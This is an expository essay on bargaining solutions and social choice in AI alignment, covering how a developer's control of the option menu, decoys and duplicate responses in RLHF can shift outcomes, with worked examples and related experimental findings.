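Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, proposes a rule that chooses the outcome and the baseline together. His example is two roommates who share the only available apartment in town and must agree on cleaning, cooking and guests. If they fail to agree, they will still live together, but nobody can say in advance on what terms. He also criticizes work on arbitration for rarely explaining why the chosen disagreement point would take effect if the parties failed to agree.

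The rule considers every pair of feasible outcomes in which neither party is worse off under s than under r. It selects the pair with the largest value of:

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

Here s is the solution and r is the reference point that replaces the disagreement point. The rule chooses them together, so that s is the ordinary Nash solution given r, and r is the Nash solution given s when all utilities are negated. Vartiainen proves that, for two parties and convex sets, this is the only rule that satisfies versions of Nash's four conditions adapted to pairs. Under the adapted version of IIA, deleting options changes nothing as long as both s and r remain available.

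This takes the choice of baseline away from the developer, but the developer still controls the menu. Suppose the menu contains P, Q, R and the option of releasing nothing, worth (0,0), and the groups may use lotteries. The rule selects (6,6) as the solution and (0,0) as the reference point, so the product of the gains is 36. If the developer adds Z, the rule selects P as the solution and Z as the reference point. Group 1 then gains 6 and Group 2 gains 9, for a product of 54. Group 2's utility falls from 6 to 4 because the developer added a policy that both groups consider worse than P, Q and R.

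## Can any rule resist every kind of menu curation?

The table shows which moves can change the outcome under each rule, assuming that the groups' utilities stay fixed and the developer breaks ties by a ranking it chose in advance. The disagreement point doesn't depend on the menu and changes only in the last two rows. A loser or decoy is a policy that neither wins nor forms part of the winning lottery. A contender is an added policy that wins, alone or as part of a lottery.

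| Move | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a loser | No change | Can change, but only if the ideal point moves | No change |
| Delete the winner | Can change | Can change | Can change; with free disposal, no group gains |
| Add a decoy | No change | Can change, but only if the ideal point moves | No change |
| Add a contender | Changes, and a group can lose | Changes, and a group can lose | Changes; with free disposal, no group loses |
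| Stage the menu | Can change | Can change | No change with free disposal; otherwise can change |
| Shift the disagreement point | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Some of these weaknesses are unavoidable. Any rule that picks from the menu must pick something else when the winning policy is removed, unless a lottery over the remaining policies can replace it. An efficient rule must also choose a new policy that every group prefers to all the old ones. A rule could leave out the disagreement point, as maximizing the sum of the groups' utilities does, but it might then leave a group worse off than it would be with no agreement.

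Finding a better rule seems more feasible for the other moves. The Nash solution is immune to decoys. With two groups and lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity, so no group loses when the menu grows but the ideal point doesn't change. A developer might hope for one rule with both protections.

### Why the protections don't combine

Rachmilevitch's *Cooperative bargaining* (2013) proves that the only rule satisfying IIA, restricted monotonicity, symmetry and insensitivity to units is the one that always selects the disagreement point. Nobody can manipulate this rule by editing the menu, because the groups get their disagreement payoffs whatever the menu contains.

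The theorems of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky already implied that no efficient rule could satisfy all these conditions. The 2013 result doesn't assume efficiency, so allowing inefficient rules doesn't help either. For two groups with lotteries and free disposal, the result can be proved in four steps, mostly with arguments that Nash and Roth used.

1. Take the triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), with disagreement at (0,0). By symmetry, the solution gives both groups the same utility, b, which is at most one-half.

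2. Suppose b is 0. A change of units can shrink any feasible set until it fits inside the triangle. The shrunken set still contains (0,0), so by IIA its solution is (0,0). The rule therefore always selects disagreement.

3. Suppose b is more than 0 but less than one-half. The rule would then be choosing a wasteful outcome that gives both groups something, which Roth's argument from IIA and insensitivity to units rules out.

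4. The only other possibility is that b is one-half. The rest of Nash's proof then applies, and the rule must be the Nash solution, which violates restricted monotonicity. The age-checked version of P, for example, left Group 2 worse off without moving the ideal point.

To get a useful rule, a developer has to drop one of the four conditions. Dropping restricted monotonicity allows the Nash solution, and dropping IIA allows Kalai–Smorodinsky. Dropping insensitivity to units allows the egalitarian solution, provided the developer can compare one group's gains with another's. Dropping symmetry allows a dictatorial rule that always gives Group 1 its favorite outcome and considers Group 2 only to break ties, which makes it a poor way to settle a dispute between groups.

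The egalitarian solution guarantees that no group loses from any enlargement of the menu. This property, called strong monotonicity, is even harder to combine with insensitivity to units. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* describes the two properties as incompatible in Nash's setting and studies them in one where the payoffs from disagreement depend on who broke off the talks.

A developer could also accept a rule that can return several winners. Nakada and Nakamura require that if no newly added option wins, all the old winners must still win. Their family of solutions ranges from the Nash solution, with equal or unequal weights, to a rule that returns every outcome that no other outcome improves on for all groups at once. A decoy cannot remove any winners under that last rule, but somebody still has to choose among the winners.

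### Between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Other rules offer part of each protection. Nakamura's weaker version of IIA applies only when the groups' best utilities are equal. He combines it with insensitivity to units, equal treatment of the groups, continuity and a form of efficiency, and proves that every rule meeting these conditions works like an arbitrator who consults a panel of experts.

Write f₁ and f₂ for the fractions of their greatest possible gains that the two groups get from a policy. For each pair of weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, an expert calculates:

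c(w) × f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂

The number c(w) is smaller for weights that the expert considers more reasonable. The expert reports the smallest result. The arbitrator scores the policy by the highest report from any expert, and the policy with the highest score wins.

The Nash solution corresponds to a single expert who considers only equal weights, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to one who considers all weights equally reasonable. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky case, the result is smallest when all the weight is on the group with the smaller fraction.

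Suppose instead that the only expert treats all weights up to two-thirds as equally reasonable and rules out larger ones. If the developer adds X, worth (16,1), to the menu of P (8,4), Q (6,6) and R (4,8) and prohibits lotteries, P beats Q by 0.5 to 0.47, so the decoy works, as it did under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the expert rules out weights above 0.55, Q stays ahead by 0.51 to 0.5, and P cannot overtake it on this menu, however highly Group 1 values X. But by Nash's theorem, only the Nash solution can be immune to decoys on every menu.

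Rachmilevitch discusses a simpler family, due to the economist Joel Sobel, that also connects the two solutions. Each rule in it selects the outcome with the highest value of:

(½ f₁^a + ½ f₂^a)^(1/a)

The number a is less than 1. The rule becomes the Nash solution as a approaches 0 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as a approaches negative infinity.

Every rule in this family selects Q from the original menu. After the developer adds X, P wins if a is below −1, Q wins if a is between −1 and about 0.33, and R wins if a is higher. Adding the losing policy X can therefore help Group 1, change nothing or help Group 2, depending on a. A developer that could choose a after seeing the groups' ratings would have another way to steer the result.

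Rachmilevitch also proposes a test for compromise rules. If a rule agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky on some menu, and the developer deletes options but leaves the winning outcome feasible, the rule's new outcome must lie between the old outcome and the new Kalai–Smorodinsky one. For example, when the developer deleted R and allowed lotteries, Kalai–Smorodinsky moved from (6,6) to (6.86, 5.14). A rule that chose (6,6) from the original menu must now choose an outcome between those two points to pass the test.

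Any rule that passes the test and meets two mild conditions gives each group at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. This guarantee limits the damage from a curated menu but doesn't prevent it. If the developer adds X and allows lotteries, Group 2 gets 5.17 under Nash and 4.77 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Any efficient rule with the guarantee must give Group 2 between 4.77 and 5.17, so Group 2 loses between 0.83 and 1.23.

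Nakamura also considers a rule that satisfies IIA in full but may depend on the relative units of the groups' utilities. Multiplying everybody's utilities by the same number must still leave the outcome unchanged. The resulting rules use nearly the same formula, but with gains in place of fractions. Decoys have no effect because the groups' best utilities don't enter the formula. The egalitarian solution is one of these rules and corresponds to Kalai–Smorodinsky in the first family.

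### Adding up the fractions

If a equals 1 in Sobel's formula, the score is the plain average of the two fractions. This average ranks policies in the same order as the sum of the fractions, which is the rule Peitler proposes, called relative utilitarianism.

| Policy | Sum without X | Sum with X |
|---|---|---|
| P (8,4) | 1 + 0.5 = **1.5** | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Q (6,6) | 0.75 + 0.75 = **1.5** | 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 |
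| R (4,8) | 0.5 + 1 = **1.5** | 0.25 + 1 = **1.25** |
| X (16,1) | – | 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 |

Without X, the three policies tie. If the developer adds X, which Group 1 loves, the only winner is R, Group 1's worst policy on the original menu. This happens because X doubles Group 1's greatest possible gain, which halves the value of each unit of Group 1's utility in the sum. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the same change moved the outcome in Group 1's favor, because that rule is designed to raise the smallest fraction.

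A developer that favors Group 2 could therefore add policies that appeal strongly to Group 1, and Group 1 would have a reason to understate how much it likes them. But the effect reverses if Group 1 values X at more than 32, because X itself then wins. If the developer is willing to release X, Group 1 might exaggerate its rating instead.

Peitler's theorem derives relative utilitarianism from efficiency, symmetry, insensitivity to units, a weakened IIA and two conditions on lotteries. The first lottery condition is no benefit of randomization. The second is that if two outcomes both win when lotteries are available, every lottery between them must win too. Full IIA is incompatible with the other conditions. The developer can restore it by dropping insensitivity to units, which gives the ordinary utilitarian rule. That rule is immune to decoys but selects X when the developer adds it.

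Peitler also designs a procedure in which the groups assess the policies themselves. Each group proposes a policy and states, for every group, what fraction of that group's greatest possible gain the policy would provide. If the proposals differ, the one whose fractions have the highest total goes to each group in turn for approval. A group can accept the policy or take a payoff equal to the fraction claimed for that group. If the claim is too high, the group takes the payoff, and the others get only their disagreement utilities. In equilibrium, all the groups propose the same policy, which is a winner under relative utilitarianism. The procedure discourages inflated claims about a policy, but the fractions still depend on each group's greatest possible gain, which the menu determines.

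### Fixing the scale in advance

A developer could keep the menu from affecting the scale by measuring utilities against a fixed reference set. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves one theorem for a scale based on the menu and another for a fixed scale. Both theorems require the planner to follow the standard theory of choice under risk, respect unanimous preferences and treat individuals alike. Each keeps one of Arrow's two restrictions and weakens the other.

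The first theorem keeps Arrow's IIA but lets the ranking depend on the menu. The only rule that qualifies sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst option on the menu and 1 for their best, then adds up the utilities. In the bargaining version, disagreement has the value 0. The second theorem keeps menu independence but lets preferences about options off the menu count. The rule that qualifies uses the worst and best of all possible options, on the menu or not. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals, or eight for two.

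Suppose the reference set contains P, Q, R, X and the option of releasing nothing. The sums are then those in the last column of the table above, whichever policies are on the menu. R beats P and Q even if the developer never lists X, and adding or deleting losing policies doesn't change the winner.

But whoever writes the reference set can now determine the outcome. If the set leaves out X, the original three policies tie. If it replaces X with a mirror-image policy worth (1,16), P wins with 1.25. Peitler and Schlag identify this problem in economist Yves Sprumont's earlier theory, which takes the reference set as given and so lets a planner handpick it. Their second theorem avoids this by requiring the set to include everything possible in the setting.

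In some settings, that requirement is easy to apply. One of their examples is whether a monopolist should be allowed to charge students and adults different prices. The reference set contains every pair of prices at or above the cost of production. Each group's score is its benefit as a fraction of what it would get if prices equaled cost. Students and adults both score 0.25 when the prices differ. With a single price, students score about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, different prices therefore give a higher total score, although consumer benefit as usually measured is higher with a single price.

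The cost of production sets a natural limit on the prices in this example, but an AI model's possible behaviors have no obvious limit of this kind. A developer would have to decide whether X counts as possible, and that decision alone could break the tie in favor of R.

### When the bargainers can delete options

The parties themselves may also be able to remove options. In *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) give the example of a firm where the union can neglect the machinery and the management can switch to technology that suits the workers less. Each side can destroy the other's favorite outcomes without hurting itself.

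They model this as a game between two parties who take turns. On each turn, a party may delete part of the feasible set, up to a small fixed area, and propose one of the remaining outcomes. If the other party accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, that party takes its turn. The parties can use lotteries and free disposal, and deletions don't affect the disagreement point. Both prefer to get the same utility sooner.

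Dasgupta and Maskin solve the game by working backwards. If the remaining set is a rectangle, its outer corner gives both parties the most they can still get, so they agree on it. Before that stage, each party wants to delete outcomes from the other's favorite end of the set. Since both can delete at the same rate, they can predict which rectangle would be left, and they agree on its corner in the first round.

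The solution is the efficient point where a line from the disagreement point divides the feasible set into two equal areas. Equivalently, the area of outcomes that give Group 1 more than the solution does equals the area of those that give Group 2 more. Dasgupta and Maskin show that this rule also follows from Nash's other conditions if a deletion condition replaces IIA. The deletion condition requires that neither group gain when equal areas are removed from the two groups' favorite ends of the feasible set.

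On the original chatbot menu, the solution is (6,6) by symmetry. After the developer adds X, the feasible set has an area of 86, and the line that halves it meets the edge at about (9.23, 4.95), between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes. To reach this outcome by deletion, each group would have to remove an area of about 20.2. Group 1 benefits from X because X adds many outcomes at Group 1's end of the set, and Group 2 would have to spend its turns deleting them.

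Decoys also work under this rule. Adding D, worth (10,1), moves the solution from (6,6) to about (6.42, 5.58), even though the lottery that produces this outcome uses only P and R. Giving the groups equal power to delete options doesn't protect them from a developer that adds options before they start deleting.

It also doesn't protect them if the developer deletes options first. Removing R from the original menu moves the solution to about (6.83, 5.17). If Group 2 could respond by removing P, which cuts an equal area from Group 1's end, only Q would remain and the outcome would return to (6,6). In Dasgupta and Maskin's game, each side can answer the other's deletions, so the threat alone produces an agreement. Dasgupta and Maskin expect some actual destruction if the parties are unsure how much damage the other can do.

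A developer can edit the menu, but the groups cannot respond with deletions of their own. Dasgupta and Maskin also study parties with unequal power to delete options, and find that the outcome can fall anywhere on the efficient edge of the feasible set, depending on the ratio of the parties' powers. If only Group 1 could delete options, or if the developer did so on its behalf, the outcome on the original menu would be P.

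## Who draws up the options in AI training today, and how do current methods respond?

In the chatbot example, the developer writes a few policies and the groups assign a value to each one. Real developers usually train models on large numbers of responses or on written principles instead, and several parties, including other AI models, help decide what those responses and principles are.

### Where the options come from

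In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, a starting model writes responses to a prompt and paid raters say which of two they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters can choose only between responses that the starting model wrote.

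Another method, constitutional AI, trains a model to follow written principles. Anthropic, for example, wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on this method usually takes the constitution as given, and in practice a company board may often decide what it contains. A variant called collective constitutional AI gathers principles from the public. Participants vote on statements and can submit their own, but the organizers supply the first statements and moderate the rest. Language models can also draft options, for example by turning participants' opinions into a joint statement.

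| Source of options | Who adds them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for raters to compare | The starting model | The developer, through its choice of prompts, sampling settings and filters |
| Statements in a public consultation | Organizers and participants | Organizers, as moderators |
| Statements drafted by a language model | The model, working from participants' opinions | Whoever runs the model; the model also excludes whatever it never proposes |
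| Company principles | The company | The company |

Bachmann and colleagues describe AI development as a series of collective decisions, starting with whether to build a system for a given use. Later decisions concern the training data, labels, model design, objectives, fine-tuning and behavior after release. A small number of people now make most of the important decisions. For each stage, Bachmann and colleagues identify the alternatives, the kind of preferences people might have, and the form the result should take. For training data, people could say what mix of sources they want, and a rule would return a share for each source. For a constitution, the candidates would be values, and the winning values would make up the document.

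Even when the public votes on a model's design, someone has to choose the options. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to disregard public opinion about the design. They suggest, among other things, letting people vote only on designs powerful enough for the task, but whoever judges which designs qualify then controls the options.

Their tests of a finished system have a similar limit. Under one test, the system should not produce an output if everybody prefers another it could have produced. A developer could pass this test by making the system unable to produce the better output, for instance through its choice of training data.

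### How duplicates affect a reward model

A reward model scores each response. In the usual design, a larger gap between two scores predicts that a larger share of raters will prefer the higher-scoring response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that training a reward model this way can act as a voting rule, the Borda count. A response's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a response drawn at random from the comparison set.

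The proof covers an idealized case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for each response. At the best fit, the average share of raters that the model predicts will prefer a response to its rivals must equal the actual average. Otherwise, raising or lowering that response's score would improve the fit. Every response faces the same pool of rivals, so a response with a higher actual average must also have a higher score.

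The choice of which responses to compare therefore matters. Suppose 100 raters compare three chatbot responses that follow policies P (frank answers), Q (safety information without doses) and R (refusal). Sixty rank them P, Q, R from best to worst, 15 rank them Q, R, P, and 25 rank them R, Q, P. The starting model then writes a second copy of the R response, and raters split evenly between the two.

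| Response | Borda score without the copy | Borda score with a copy of R |
|---|---|---|
| P | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.575 | **0.63** |
| R | 0.325 | 0.38 |

P wins 60% of raters against each rival, so duplicating R, the least popular response, doesn't change P's average. Q wins 40% against P and 75% against R, so counting R twice raises Q's average above P's. Q then wins, although 60% of raters still prefer P to Q.

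Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates arise naturally because a language model tends to phrase the same answer in many ways. The number of versions often depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses. Developers can often find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle.

Many developers train the reward model on only the majority's choice for each pair, not on how the raters split. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes each one wins. In the example, P wins every contest, so it ranks first with or without the copy.

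Some voting rules ignore exact clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, but this protection can fail for near-clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studied three such rules using two measures of how close a pair of candidates is to being clones. With four or more candidates, removing one of two near-clones can change the winner under all three rules, however close the pair is. In data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberative juries, such changes were less likely the closer the pair was to being exact clones.

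The starting model also influences the result after the reward model is complete. In the standard theory, the trained chatbot's probability of giving a response y is proportional to:

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(β × score of y)

The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the scores count. If the starting model cannot produce a response, neither can the trained model, however much raters would have liked it.

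In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) compare the training formula to a hidden ballot box. They say it is an open problem who should choose the principles and weights behind a learned voting rule, and how others could contest those choices.

### When everyone agrees

The choice of comparisons can even make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle in a constitution, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter that compares responses. They study reward models that score every response with a single formula, so training cannot adjust each score separately.

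In an example from earlier work, responses are points on a plane. One principle favors points further up and to the right, while the other favors points to the left. The principles conflict over three responses, and with suitable weights, training resolves the conflict by rewarding points to the right. The example then adds near-copies of the responses. One copy lies slightly up and to the left of its original, where both principles favor it over the original, but the reward model gives it a lower score.

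Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such failures remain possible with some more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree. They explain that more common kinds of comparison in the data can have more influence on the result. The three bargaining solutions never choose an option if another feasible option is better for every group.

### Why bargaining solutions ignore exact copies

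The three bargaining solutions depend only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point. Listing R twice adds no new combination of utilities, so it doesn't change the outcome. A near-copy adds a point close to an existing one, which can move the outcome only slightly if the groups can use lotteries. On a finite menu without lotteries, a near-copy can change the outcome more when two policies are almost tied, as when a small improvement to P broke its tie with R.

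But copies can still affect the outcome if the disagreement point depends on how many times each policy is listed. Suppose the developer says it will pick a listed policy at random if talks fail. With P, Q and R on the menu, this fallback gives the two groups expected utilities of (6, 6). Listing P twice changes them to (6.5, 5.5). In both cases, no agreement would make both groups better off than the fallback, so all three rules select the fallback. The extra copy therefore moves half a unit of utility from Group 2 to Group 1.

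Copies could also distort the utilities that the bargaining rule takes as inputs, even though the rule ignores copies. If the developer estimates each group's utilities with a reward model, the estimates may depend on which responses the raters compared.

### When a language model writes the drafts

When a language model writes the options, participants can express their opinions freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, which may reduce the organizers' power. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, recognize this advantage but argue that the approach can give the model a new form of agenda control. They discuss the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and then uses a voting procedure to choose among them. Even if the vote is fair, the model's drafts determine which statements are available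 and which parts of people's opinions are emphasized. Another method prompts a model to write a statement that meets a fairness goal and relies on the model to succeed.

Blair and Larson apply fairness rules while the text is being written. They represent each participant with a language model that has that person's opinion in its prompt. A base model proposes next tokens (words or parts of words), which creates a tree of possible statements. A participant's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would write it. One version chooses a lottery over statements that maximizes the product of these utilities, as the Nash solution does when disagreement gives everyone zero utility. Another searches for the single statement that is best for the least satisfied participant, which is the egalitarian aim.

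Their small illustration has one participant who favors solar power and another who favors nuclear power.

| Statement | Utility for solar supporter | Utility for nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio is both participants' favorite, so all three bargaining rules select it. If the base model had never generated that statement, and the rule had to pick a single one, all three would select "go nuclear", which gives the solar supporter 0.20 instead of 0.56. Neither participant would know that a better statement was possible.

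Blair and Larson tested the lottery on a small artificial tree. Under the lottery, no group of participants could use its proportional share of the probability to do better for its members. Some group could when the statement with the highest total utility was chosen, and also when every statement had the same chance.

They then tested the search for a single statement on three political questions. They scored each statement by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is, under the least satisfied participant's model. Lower scores are better.

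| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
| Search that looks four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favors the search methods, because they optimized the same kind of score that Blair and Larson used to judge the results. The original Habermas Machine also used a different language model, which may partly explain its poor score. In a separate test with 42 people's views on abortion, the probabilities from the participants' models correlated fairly weakly with the people's own ratings of statements, though the correlation rose when the prompts included more of each person's opinion.

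The base model still limits which statements are considered. In the test that looked four tokens ahead, it proposed only two tokens at each step. Blair and Larson also suggest grouping tokens into larger blocks to reduce computation, which removes some statements, and they judge fairness only among those that remain. But they prove that the best Nash product on the full set can exceed the best on the reduced set by any factor, because the reduction may remove the statements that everyone values highly.

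### An agenda setter who needs a majority

Political economists have studied a similar power in legislatures, where a committee chair may control which proposals come to a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a single agenda setter who makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, voters choose between the proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next round's default. The policy that wins the last vote takes effect. Voters look ahead to later rounds, and the agenda setter cannot commit to future proposals.

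An earlier version of *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with four policies. The agenda setter ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, and the initial default is policy 4.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| C | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

In each round, the agenda setter proposes its favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current default. It proposes 3 when the default is 4, 2 when the default is 3, and 1 when the default is 2. With three rounds, the votes go as follows.

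1. The agenda setter proposes 3. If it passes, the remaining two rounds will lead to 1. If it fails, they will lead from 4 to 2. Voters A and C prefer 1 to 2, so they approve 3.

2. The agenda setter proposes 2. If it passes, the last round will lead to 1. If it fails, the last round will lead from 3 to 2. Voters A and C again prefer 1 to 2, so they approve the proposal.

3. The agenda setter proposes 1 against 2, and the same two voters approve it.

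The agenda setter gets its favorite policy, even though all three voters prefer the original default. If it had to announce a fixed list of proposals in advance, the best it could get would be 2.

Ali and colleagues call a set of policies manipulable if, for every policy other than the agenda setter's favorite, there is another that both the agenda setter and a majority of voters prefer. Their main theorem is that, with enough rounds, the agenda setter gets its favorite, or comes as close to it as it likes, from every starting point if and only if the set is manipulable. In standard models where policies vary along dimensions such as spending and taxation, this condition almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the agenda setter can add payments to its proposals, in which case three rounds are enough under majority voting.

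The deadline matters because related studies find that an agenda setter has much less power when voters can reopen the question forever, which gives the agenda setter a reason to invent a deadline. It may also gain by combining the question with unrelated ones, even settled ones, because this adds dimensions to the vote.

A developer that offered users one policy change at a time, and adopted whatever a majority approved, would have much the same power. Bargaining differs because each group can veto an agreement. If each of the three voters could veto a move away from policy 4, policy 1 could not win. The staged offers described earlier instead moved the disagreement point, and they left no group worse off than at the original one.

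### Bargaining solutions in machine learning

Several recent papers use bargaining solutions in machine learning, but they define the feasible set and the disagreement point in different ways.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies models that developers retrain repeatedly on selected examples of the models' own output. If the selection always follows one preference, the model eventually produces only a narrow range of outputs. The paper's method instead chooses at random between two preferences each time, using the first with probability q. If the two preferences favor very different outputs, and some further assumptions hold, the model approaches a mixture in which a share q of the outputs suits the first preference.

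They show that this mixture is a weighted Nash solution. The feasible set contains only mixtures of the two sides' favored outputs, and each side's disagreement utility is what it would get from the other side's favored outputs. If a share s of the outputs suits the first side, its gain is proportional to s and the other side's gain is proportional to 1 − s. The weighted Nash product is therefore proportional to:

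s^q × (1 − s)^(1−q)

This is largest when s equals q, however strongly either side feels. Whoever sets q therefore determines the outcome.

The disagreement point depends on the menu, as it did when the developer set the baseline at each group's worst listed policy. A more extreme favorite for Group 1, such as X, would again lower Group 2's fallback and move the outcome in Group 1's favor. The theorem also assumes that outputs outside the two favored sets become less common every round, which excludes cases where both sides find a compromise attractive.

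Falahati and colleagues' experiments only partly match this result. They retrained an image generator on two preferences, each favoring one class of image, and measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 0 if all the images belong to one class and about 2.3 if ten classes are equally common. Entropy was 1.10 with equal weights, compared with 0.03 for a single preference. But with a 30–70 split, the less common preference almost disappeared. Entropy was only 0.04, whereas a mixture of two classes in those proportions would score about 0.61.

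*Maximin Relative Improvement*, which applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to prediction, also shows that an older method is a form of the egalitarian solution. That method maximizes the smallest reduction in error that any group gets compared with a baseline.

| Work | Rule | Feasible set | Disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and Larson | Nash | Lotteries over the statements in the tree | Zero utility, by implication |
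| Falahati and colleagues | Weighted Nash | Mixtures of two sets of favored outputs | Each side's utility from the other side's favored outputs |
| *Maximin Relative Improvement* | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Combinations of group errors that the permitted predictors can achieve | Each group's error under a simple baseline predictor |

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* lists a 2024 method called Pessimistic Nash Bargaining for language models with several groups of raters. Nash learning from human feedback uses a different idea of Nash's, the equilibrium of a competitive game. The goal is a model whose responses raters prefer at least half the time against those of any rival model, and the method has no disagreement point.

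No developer is known to have used the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution to align a deployed model. Bachmann and colleagues say that RLHF rarely uses explicit voting rules either.

The usual feedback data would also make it hard to apply a bargaining solution. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every rater a utility of 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same average, but the first has a higher product of utilities. If each rater makes only one comparison, the developer cannot tell whether an even split means that nobody cares much or that two halves of the population disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases under fairly mild assumptions.

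## Do options that are not chosen sway people who bargain?

People who can split money equally usually do so, whatever else is on offer. When no equal split is available, or the equal split pays too little, adding an option that few people choose can shift agreements by up to 20 percentage points.

### Capping what one side can get

*Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) tested Nash's conditions with 30 pairs of male students. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar. Another ten did the same, but Player 1 could receive at most 60 cents. An equal split was still possible, so under IIA the cap should not matter. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the cap should help Player 2, because it lowers the most Player 1 could get to 60 cents while Player 2 could still get the whole dollar. Player 2 should then receive 62.5 cents and Player 1 37.5 cents. All 20 pairs split the dollar equally.

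The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to Player 1 and 1 cent to Player 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units used to measure each player's payoff, so both give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to Player 1 and 30 cents to Player 2. All ten pairs gave Player 1 only 20 chips, so each player earned 40 cents. The egalitarian solution, applied to money, predicts the result in all three conditions.

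An equal split of a dollar is such an obvious agreement that people might choose it with or without a cap. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, used more varied problems with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs earned real money. The 12 versions of the task differed in how many eggs each side's hens laid, how many hens each side kept if talks failed, and whether one side paid a 66% tax on earnings above a limit.

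A tax that starts above the usual agreement removes only options that people were not choosing. In one version, the two sides were identical except that one paid the tax on anything above 75, its half share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give that side about 66 and the other about 84, but the overwhelming majority of pairs still divided the hens equally. Across all such versions, the tax lowered the taxed side's earnings by less than 3 units, which was not significant at the 5% level. In two other versions, the tax started low enough to rule out the usual agreement, and the taxed side lost more than 10 units.

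### Adding a third option to a menu of two

Nydegger and Owen also described a case in which they expected people to violate IIA. Two diners must order the same dish to get a discount. The first prefers steak, the second prefers roast beef, and they settle on steak. The waiter then mentions shrimp, which the first diner likes least and the second likes most. Roast beef is now both diners' second choice, and Nydegger and Owen thought they would probably switch to it.

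Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, tested this idea and a related one, both from research on individual choice. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option puts it in the middle. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a new one is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. For example, somebody choosing between a large apartment and a well-located one may lean towards the large one after seeing a third that is slightly smaller than the large one and in a slightly worse location.

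In the first experiment, 272 participants each bargained over 22 menus, changing partners every round. Each option specified a payoff for each person. Each pair had two minutes to chat and click on the same option, and otherwise both got nothing. They could choose only a single option, not a lottery over options. The second experiment repeated some menus and added new ones, with about 128 pairs for most menus. The table gives the percentage of all pairs that agreed on each option.

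| Original options | Added option | Option it was meant to help | Share before | Share after | Share for added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40,60), (60,40) | (80,20) | (60,40) | 46% | 55% | 3% |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (120,40) | (65,55) | 75% | 88% | 1% |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (55,45) | (65,55) | 75% | 88% | 0% |
| (60,140), (95,65) | (85,55) | (95,65) | 66% | 86% | 0% |
| (40,120), (50,50) | (120,40) | (50,50) | 69% | 77% | 9% |
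| (40,120), (60,60) | (30,130) | (40,120) | 7% | 11% | 0% |

The first five increases were statistically significant, but the last was not. If a pair's utility for an option depends only on that option, adding another option should never make the first more popular, so Galeotti and colleagues reject IIA as a description of these bargainers. This argument doesn't require people to be selfish. A dislike of inequality could explain why most pairs chose (65,55) over (40,120), but not why more did so once (55,45) was available.

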